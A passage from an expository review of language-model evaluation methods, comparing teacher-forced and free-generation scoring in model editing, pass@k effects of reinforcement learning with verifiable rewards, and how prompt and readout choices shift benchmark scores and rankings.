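With greedy decoding and the same prompt, teacher forcing inflates scores only by giving partial credit. If every token is correct under teacher forcing, the model will generate the same tokens on its own, since each correct token becomes the input for the next step. If any token is wrong, the model's own answer will first go wrong at the same position as under teacher forcing. If only fully correct answers counted, the teacher-forced score would equal exact-match accuracy in free generation cut off at the answer's length.

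### The same edits under two protocols

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods under the usual protocol and a more realistic one. FT-M is plain fine-tuning of selected weights on the new answer. ROME and MEMIT locate feed-forward layers that seem to hold a fact and calculate a change to their weights. MEND trains a second network to convert fine-tuning gradients into weight changes. GRACE and WISE store edits in an added memory.

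The usual protocol gives the model the bare question, feeds it the correct answer's tokens as it predicts each next one (teacher forcing), limits the output to the correct answer's length, and scores the share of tokens that match. The realistic protocol puts an instruction before the question ("Please answer the question:"), lets the model write until it produces a stop token such as a full stop or line break, and has GPT-4o-mini judge the reply.

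Yang and colleagues used two established sets of edits, ZsRE and CounterFact, and built a third, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three question-answering benchmarks. On QAEdit, they scored each model only on questions it had originally answered wrongly. The table gives reliability on QAEdit when each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat, customary | Llama-2-7b-chat, realistic | Mistral-7b, customary | Mistral-7b, realistic | Llama-3-8b, customary | Llama-3-8b, realistic |
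|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 100.0% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.3% | 54.4% | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 55.5% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 85.0% | 56.3% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 99.1% | 1.8% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 97.9% | 2.4% | 91.0% | 12.1% |

The average over all three models falls from 95.6% to 38.9%. The averages also fall from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions are not the main reason for the drop.

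The protocol changes the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. GRACE beats ROME in all nine combinations of model and dataset under the customary protocol, but loses to it in all nine under the realistic one. Plain fine-tuning also beats ROME in all nine under the customary protocol, but loses to it in five under the realistic one.

### How much of the gap comes from teacher forcing

The two protocols differ in four ways, so Yang and colleagues varied each one separately on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as steps from one protocol to the other, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it. The averages are calculated from their scores.

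| Protocol | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Add the instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| Replace teacher forcing with free decoding | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 75.1% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 54.6% |
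| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 34.4% |

On this path, no longer supplying the correct tokens accounts for 19 of the 63 points lost. But the share depends on the prompt. With the bare question, removing teacher forcing lowers the score by only 4 points, using the judge lowers it by 2.5, and letting the model decide when to stop lowers it by 61. Models prompted with exactly the question used for the edit rarely make an early mistake, so supplying the correct tokens helps them little, but many of them don't stop generating.

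Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. If the stopping rule counts as part of it, teacher forcing accounts for 39 of the 63 points with the instruction and 65 of the 67 without it. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that feeding in the correct tokens and fixing the length together cause most of the difference, but feeding in the tokens often contributes less than fixing the length.

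Adding the instruction to the prompt is enough to reverse the order of GRACE and ROME, even with teacher forcing still on. It takes GRACE from 99.8% to 41.2%. GRACE retrieves a stored edit when a prompt resembles the original one, and the added words probably prevent the match. Replacing teacher forcing leaves all five methods in the same order when the prompt is the bare question, but with the instruction added, FT-M goes from 0.7 points ahead of ROME to 5.1 points behind.

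The stopping rule produces a larger reversal. With the bare question, free decoding and the judge held fixed, FT-M scores 100.0% and ROME 95.4% when the evaluator cuts the reply at the answer's length. When generation runs until the model ends its own reply, FT-M scores 20.2% and ROME 47.8%. The size of FT-M's drop depends on the judge's instructions to mark a repeated correct answer as incorrect. That is reasonable for a product that shows raw replies, but a reply that repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times still tells the user who won the first Nobel Prize in physics.

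### One edit or a thousand

In practice, a developer would make many edits to the same model. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and then tested them all.

For ROME on Llama-2-7b-chat, the customary score fell from 95.5% after single edits to 11.4% after 1,000, and the realistic score fell from 58.5% to 0.1%. The successive edits had damaged the model so badly that even teacher forcing could not hide it. FT-M was quite different. Its customary score fell only from 100.0% to 97.3% and its realistic score from 61.1% to 53.1%, so most of its shortfall comes from the protocol. (The questions for the long run are a subset that all three models had originally failed, so the comparison with single edits is not exact.)

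The number of edits can also change which method scores best. Under the realistic protocol, ROME scores 58.5% and WISE 21.6% after single edits, but after 1,000 edits ROME scores 0.1% and WISE 19.5%. After 1,000 edits, FT-M, WISE and GRACE rank first, second and third under both protocols for all three models. At that point, the protocol changes the scores much more than the ranking. Yang and colleagues report an average realistic score of 9.3% for the methods other than FT-M, but that average includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 2.8%.

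### Plain fine-tuning, done differently

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, argues that earlier studies put fine-tuning at a disadvantage by training on each edit until the model had memorised it before moving to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Training repeatedly over the whole set, as fine-tuning normally does, raised FT-M's score on Mistral-7B after 1,000 ZsRE edits from 41.1% to 100.0%. Both scores were measured with free generation.

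They also added an end marker to the target answers for every method, because earlier implementations had left it out. This should help with the failure to stop, but it can't fully explain the improvement. In the group's earlier study, FT-M scored 46.5% on Mistral-7B without the marker, more than the 41.1% it scored with the marker and the old training order.

Fine-tuning with a better choice of layers and larger batches scored 99.0% on LLaMA3-8B after 3,000 ZsRE edits, against 66.7% for the best specialised editor. It had the advantage of revisiting earlier edits, which requires keeping them and training again when new ones arrive. The comparison doesn't include teacher-forced scores, so we can't tell whether a different method would have scored highest under the usual protocol.

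### Other comparisons of the rankings

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, scored the same edited models under teacher forcing and in free generation after long runs of successive edits. On MQuAKE, a set of edits for testing multi-step reasoning, the editor AlphaEdit scored 98.6% with Qwen2.5-7B under teacher forcing, ahead of 95.8% for their own method, GLIME. In free generation, AlphaEdit scored 20.1% and GLIME 77.2%. The order also reversed on ZsRE, by smaller margins, but GLIME led under both protocols on Llama-3.1-8B.

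The weights stay the same across these reversals, but the grading probably changed along with the decoding, since several weak methods scored higher in free generation than under teacher forcing. AlphaEdit's 20.1% is also hard to interpret as a failure to learn the facts, because the same model answered 38.9% of paraphrased questions correctly in free generation.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no such reversal. On ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it, RLEdit 93.6% and 72.5%, and UltraEdit 89.9% and 58.5%. The unedited model scored 45.7% and 18.1%, so nearly half of a teacher-forced score may not come from the edit.

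In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) added a third scoring method, which checks whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This is restricted scoring with two permitted answers. They made 16 edits at a time and tested 2,048 examples from each dataset. The table shows CounterFact scores for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. The in-context editor puts the new facts in the prompt without changing any weights.

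| Method | Teacher forcing | New answer against old | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| In-context editor | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
| No edit | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% |

MEMIT ranks first only when the model has to choose between two answers, which is the usual measure for CounterFact and the one used in the MEMIT paper. LoRA beats MEMIT under teacher forcing but loses to it by two points in free generation. That gap is small, but the same reversal appears on GPT2-XL.

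On RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit, the unedited GPT-J ranked below every editor under teacher forcing, with 35.3%, but first in free generation, with 54.3%. This reversal is harder to interpret than the ones between a fix and no fix in the counting and multiple-choice cases, because the grader accepted any reply that contained the expected answer in its first 20 tokens. When Pohl and colleagues checked longer replies by hand, they found matches unrelated to the question. One model, asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, got credit for "Rome" because it eventually mentioned Rome as a supposed birthplace.

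### Whether a high score means the fact was stored

One defense of teacher forcing is that it tests whether a fact is in the weights, and that rambling or a bad opening is a separate problem. Garcia's digit-row repair also scores well only when the protocol sets the position of the answer, which shows that a change can be real without appearing in freely generated text.

Liu and colleagues have strong evidence against this defence as applied to the usual token-by-token score. They asked an unedited Llama3-8B 2,000 ZsRE questions and had another model judge whether its free replies agreed with the reference answers. The teacher-forced score was 40.6% on questions where the reply agreed with the reference and 37.6% where it did not. The score is therefore a poor test of storage, because it barely separates facts the model knows from facts it doesn't.

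Feeding in the correct text can also be misleading during training. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes edits that teach a model a whole passage of new facts. The later facts look easy to predict even before the edit, because the correct earlier text contains clues to them, and the edited model then struggles to recall them without that text.

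Free generation may not show whether the fact was stored either. Gu and colleagues object that Yang and colleagues' judge had to grade replies of up to 512 tokens when most answers are shorter than five. They propose a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses between the new answer and its old one. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, compared with 41.9% for RLEdit, 37.3% for UltraEdit and 33.7% for the unedited model. Gu and colleagues conclude that RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly taught the model to produce the right words without replacing the old belief. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a similar gap when edited models had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false.

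Both tests also change the prompt, and GRACE's collapse shows that a few added words can stop an edit from working. A wrong choice may mean that the model stored the fact in a form that only the original question retrieves. Either way, the edit has failed for a developer whose users will phrase questions in their own way.

Teacher forcing does take less compute, since one pass through the model checks every position. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to search millions of sentences for text that the model OLMo-7B has memorised. Of 6,831 candidates that passed a loose teacher-forced screen, 634 came close enough to the original in free generation to count as memorised, and 336 matched all 20 tokens exactly. Much of this drop occurred because the screen accepted partial matches. If it had required all 20 tokens to be correct, it should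 have found the 336 exact matches without any free generation, because greedy decoding from the same text would have produced the same tokens.

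## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: one sample or many

Most of the protocols so far grade one reply per question. When a developer trains a model to reason better, whether it beats the original model can depend on how many replies the evaluator samples per question. Even with a single reply, the size of the gain depends on how well the evaluator measured the original model.

### Training on answers a program can check

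Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

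GRPO, a widely used version, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution.

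### Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds

pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula used earlier for the coverage of random guesses. pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy.

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k because they don't know p. Putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator uses n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, of which c are correct:

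pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 groups contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 77.8%. The simpler formula with p = 0.2 would give 67.2%.

Suppose a trained model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest. It scores 50% at any k, where k is the number of answers sampled per problem. If the model it started from has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each try, it scores 20% at k = 1, 49% at k = 3, 59% at k = 4 and 89% at k = 10. Training therefore appears to raise the score by 30 points when the evaluator samples one answer, but to lower it by 39 points when the evaluator samples ten.

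### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (In this debate, the "base model" is whatever model the reinforcement learning started from, even if it already had instruction tuning.) For maths, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions trained by SimpleRL-Zoo, a public project. They also tested models trained for code and for maths problems with images.

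They used the same prompt and sampling settings for both models in each pair, and took 128 samples per problem on most maths tests and 1,024 on the small competition sets. The trained models led with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

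Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but adds no new ones. Their evidence that it adds no new solutions is weaker. They showed that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they sampled those solutions from only two problems. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not.

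In their own controlled runs, too, the trained models don't always fall below the base model at large k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256. On a harder test of 821 problems, three scored slightly higher and three slightly lower. The loss at k = 256 became clear as GRPO training continued. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the harder test rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. A developer choosing between those two checkpoints would pick the later one based on pass@1 and the earlier one based on pass@256.

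### Lucky guesses

One reply to these results is that a base model can reach the right answer by luck, given enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, with another model judging the reasoning. The Qwen2.5-32B base model caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning, under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter score at every k up to 1,024.

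The stricter score depends on the judge, whose mistakes may not affect both models equally. If a base model solves a hard problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts, wrongly rejecting those two solutions makes the problem count as unsolved. A trained model that solves the same problem hundreds of times would still get credit for it even after two such mistakes.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. Each model had solved 25 of these problems on GSM8K, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one ambiguous case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. In these small samples, the base model doesn't seem to have benefited more from luck than the trained model. They also found crossings on coding problems, where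 a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by chance.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. This helps explain why pass@1 rises, but it doesn't rule out a drop in pass@k at large k, because training on one problem also changes what the model does on others.

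### Longer training and the 2026 retests

Another reply is that earlier runs stopped too soon. ProRL argued, based on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that prolonged reinforcement learning over several kinds of task widens the range of problems a model can solve.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested ProRL and other public models with stricter statistics. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead used a confidence band that covers the whole curve, and counted a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one.

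Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per reply, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. The nine included the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the original study, whose curves all appeared to cross between k = 25 and k = 74. But failing the test is weak evidence that the curves don't cross, because in Yang's simulation the test would detect ProRL's estimated crossing at the 16,000-token limit only 14% of the time.

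The token limit could also create or hide a crossing, because base models tend to write longer replies and reach the limit more often. The table shows results for DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its base model on the same 1,000 problems. The last two columns give DeepScaleR's lead in points.

| Token limit | Base replies cut off | DeepScaleR replies cut off | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested |
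|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) |

Only the 32,000-token crossing met Yang's standard. On coding problems, lowering the limit from 8,000 to 2,000 tokens made DeepScaleR and ProRL score below their base model at every k tested, because at 2,000 tokens the trained models hit the limit more often.

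For a cleaner test, Yang gathered 1,060 competition problems that did not appear in DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens. DeepScaleR led its base model by 7.6 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.0 at k = 128. ProRL went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind, so prolonged training did not prevent the base model from overtaking it. Two 7B models showed no significant loss, and one of them, AceReason, was still 0.8 points ahead at k = 128.

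The average loss is small, but performance on individual problems can change greatly. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Yang attributes the loss at large k to the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which training helps if the model's most common answer is right and does harm if the right answer is present but less common.

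### Whether training can add anything new

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. A fall in pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Some of the apparent gains will be sampling noise, though, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

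They argue that most updates are wasted if the goal is a high pass@256. A problem solved once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so further training on it can't raise that score but still makes the model's answers less varied. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), mostly skips problems the model already solves. The table compares BBG with GRPO on MATH-500, both starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

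| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 91.6% | 96.6% |

GRPO is the better fix at k = 1, but BBG is better at k = 4. The weights, problems, sampling settings and parser stay the same across each row, so this is a matched reversal between two fixes with only four samples. The differences are a few points on one test and come from one base model, but the ranking also reverses on the 2025 AIME, where GRPO leads at k = 1 and BBG leads at k = 256.

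*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of why such trade-offs occur. It treats a model as choosing from the same fixed set of strategies for every problem. Suppose a base model uses strategy A on 60% of attempts and strategy B on 40%. Only A works on 80% of the problems, and only B works on the rest. The model's pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. Training rewards A more often, so its share might rise to 90%. That raises pass@1 to 74% but lowers pass@10 from 99.9% to 93.0%, because the model now rarely tries B.

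Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The curves must cross if, in addition, only strategies with below-average success solve the base model's hardest problems. Neither condition has to hold in practice. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without lowering the success rate on any problem.

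Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. The theory comes close to assuming this, because in it training only changes how often a model uses each strategy and never improves a strategy or adds one.

By late 2026, there was good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model worse at large k, but also that it doesn't always. The general claim that it adds no new ability has much weaker support. These studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the loss in Yang's cleanest test was about 2 points. Supervised training on worked solutions seems to avoid this loss, at least in Yang's controlled runs from one 1.5B model. In those runs, four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, while the supervised version stayed ahead of it throughout.

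A high pass@256 is useful only if something can pick the right answer out of the samples. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that. In the multiple-choice case, the selector was too weak to make use of most of the extra coverage. For a product that shows users a single answer, pass@1 is the more relevant score.

### How well was the base model measured?

Many papers may have exaggerated how much training helps at k = 1, though whether it helps was never the main dispute. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested public reasoning models under one set of conditions, with several runs per test and sampling settings tuned for each model.

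Some gains disappeared in the new tests. Open-RS's developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points over a distilled 1.5B model from DeepSeek, but Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME and its base model 28.7%. Other gains remained, such as Oat-Zero's on MATH-500, where it scored 79.4% against 64.3% for its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the 2025 AIME, however, the two scored 8.8% and 8.7%.

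Chance alone makes small tests unreliable. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Scores also depended on the sampling settings. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes replies more varied. Changing it between 0 and 1 moved some models' scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. DeepScaleR led its base model by 8.3 points on the 2024 AIME, so a poor choice of temperature for one of the two models could double that lead or erase it.

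Hochlehnert and colleagues also looked for a loss at larger k and found no consistent one, but they stopped at k = 10. In their results, DeepScaleR's lead on the 2024 AIME shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, and Yang places the model's first loss somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers. They found that most reported scores for the base models well below those from the models' developers or from the standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did when measured properly. They suggest that better prompts, sampling settings and parsers could have produced the same gains without training.

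*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven, reported that even random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper gives the model's base score as 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the standardised tests. The table shows how the gains change if we use the higher base score.

| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Implied trained score | Gain over 64.3% |
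|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | 78.5% | +14.2 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | +24.1 | 73.5% | +9.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8% | +6.5 |
| Correct format only | +13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

The effect of rewarding format alone changes from a large gain to a small loss. However, the trained scores still come from the original set-up, so the comparison isn't matched, and a better prompt or parser might have raised those scores too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers in the same way, so their work shows that the reported gains are unreliable but not how large the true gains are. The Oat-Zero result is better evidence of the true gain because the same evaluators tested both models. Its 15.1-point gain suggests that training on correct answers does help this base model, by about half as much as the original comparison implied.

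### Prompts, token limits and parsers

Changing the prompt can raise a model's score nearly as much as training does. In the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards. Adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised it by 15.0 points. These results fit the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, which explains the random-reward gain by a feature of GRPO that limits the size of each update. This feature can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information.

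To keep the comparison fair, Yue and colleagues gave base models the same prompt as the trained models, with no worked examples. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH-500 in this setup, against 64.6% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Using the same prompt for both models can still favour the one that was trained on it.

A short token limit has a similar effect. DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 fell from 19.1 points to 7.6 when Yang raised the limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so more than half of the original lead came from the base model reaching the limit before it finished its answers.

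The parser's effect is harder to isolate because switching evaluation software often changes other things too. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two packages that differ in their prompt templates and in how they extract answers. S1.1-7B, a model trained on worked solutions, scored 22.2% on the 2024 AIME with one and 17.7% with the other. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model scored 26.6% with both, so its lead over S1.1-7B grew from 4.4 to 8.9 points. Chen and colleagues changed only the parser, accepting a reply if any of its boxed answers was right. The base model's score rose on every benchmark, although trained models also benefited.

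### Learning the format or learning to solve

A maths checker typically rewards an attempt only if it can find the answer, often in a box at the end. Training therefore teaches a model to finish in time and put its answer where the checker can find it, as well as to reason. Training can raise pass@1 without enabling the model to solve any new problems, because the checker can read more of its correct solutions. A higher on-format rate raises full-vocabulary accuracy in much the same way.

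Suppose a base model reasons correctly on 60% of its attempts at a problem, but the parser can read only two thirds of those solutions. Its pass@1 is 40%. Training that fixes only the format raises this to 60%. At k = 10, the scores are 99.4% before training and 99.99% after, because ten attempts almost always include a readable correct solution. We would therefore expect the trained model's lead to shrink as k grows if it had learned only the format. We would expect the same if training made correct reasoning more frequent on problems the model could already solve, so we can't use the shape of the curve to tell which occurred.

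Drawing more samples doesn't always make up for format problems. In Yang's tests, the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model failed to finish 78% of its replies within 8,000 tokens, compared with 2% for the SimpleRL-Zoo version. The trained model's lead grew from 26.2 points at k = 1 to 38.1 at k = 128. This may be because the base model almost never finished its replies on some problems, or because training also improved its reasoning.

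Learning the format can't by itself explain why a trained model falls behind at large k, because it wouldn't make any problem harder to solve. Yang checked the problems that trained models had stopped solving and found that over 99% of the replies ended normally with a boxed answer that the parser could read but that was wrong.

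## Comparing whole models: when a new readout keeps the order and when it does not

Most of the reversals described so far are between fixes to the same model, or between a fix and no fix. Developers also use benchmarks to choose between separate models. In those comparisons, a new protocol often changes every score but not the ranking.

Suppose model A leads model B, and a new protocol costs each of them some points. (The cost is negative if a score rises.) Then

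new lead = old lead − (A's cost − B's cost).

The order of two models reverses only if the leader loses more points than its rival and the difference is larger than its original lead. Whether the order is stable therefore depends on how large the gap between the models is and how unevenly the new format affects them.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, traced the difference to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used the Harness, EleutherAI's open-source library. At the time, the Harness compared the probabilities of four whole answers, each made up of the option's letter and text. The table compares the Harness scores with those from the original MMLU code and from HELM.

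| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |

Falcon-40B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked first only under the Harness. Moving from the original code to the Harness cost LLaMA-65B 14.8 points and Falcon-40B 3.1. The difference of 11.7 points was larger than LLaMA's original lead of 7.8, so the order reversed. (The prompts also differed slightly, so the readout may not explain the whole change.)

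The original code and HELM put these five models in the same order, although one uses restricted scoring and the other reads generated text. Three weaker models changed places, but they all scored between 25% and 28%, about what guessing would give. The prompts probably explain much of the close agreement. They contained five worked examples, each ending in an answer letter, which makes a model likely to write a letter next and keeps its on-format rate high.

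Results from Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) also suggest that trends can hold when the decoder changes. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, they put up to 2,000 worked examples in the prompt and asked models to classify short texts. They tested three versions of Llama-2 with and without constrained decoding. Without constrained decoding, accuracy was lower, especially on tests with many labels, but it still rose as they added examples. On one test, it seemed to level off slightly earlier.

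The trend was large enough to persist when the overall level of accuracy changed considerably. With constrained decoding, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of the version with the longest context by 36.8 points on average. But two models with close scores may change order even when the trend is similar.

### What standardisation followed

EleutherAI's contributors changed the Harness to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM launched an MMLU leaderboard that used one simple prompt format for all models, and published every prompt and prediction. CRFM said it launched the leaderboard partly because developers had been reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts.

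The Allen Institute for AI went further and wrote a standard for ten multiple-choice tests, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). It fixes the wording of the prompt, the five worked examples and the test questions. It also addresses the choice between two formulations, on which earlier evaluators had differed. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists lettered options and the evaluator scores the letters. In the cloze formulation, the prompt leaves out the options, and the evaluator scores the text of each possible answer separately. Long answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the standard also specifies how to correct for length on each test.

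The OLMES paper lists scores that six earlier sources published for seven models on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, to show why a standard was needed. Llama2-13B's score ranges from 48.8% to 67.6%. Llama3-8B leads it by 0.8 points on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the cloze formulation, and by 11.0 points in Meta's Llama 3 model card, which used the multiple-choice formulation.

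The order is much more stable than the scores. Across the six sources and OLMES itself, only MPT-7B and Falcon-7B ever change places, and MPT-7B leads in just one source, by 0.2 points. So readers could usually tell from the published scores which of two models was better, but could not rely on them for the size of the gap.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the institute's OLMo 2 models, follows the standard by scoring each model in both formulations and keeping the better result. Otherwise, small models that can't yet handle lettered options would lose many points because of the format. But two models' scores in the same column may then come from different formulations, and keeping the better of two scores slightly favours a model whose scores are mostly noise.

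### Yes or no, A or B

Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, tested whether the order of models that answer questions about images depends on the readout. The questions came from POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, such as "Is there a couch in the image?" Zeng and colleagues used four kinds of restricted scoring on the same 500 questions:

- The bare readout compares the logits of "yes" and "no".
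- The surface-form readout keeps the same prompt but also considers other spellings of each word, such as capitalised ones, and uses the highest logit for each answer.
- The letter readout adds "A. yes" and "B. no" to the prompt and compares the logits of A and B.
- The reversed readout swaps the two options.

| Model | Bare | Surface form | Letters | Letters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8% | 75.0% | 51.6% | 44.6% |
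| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 86.0% |

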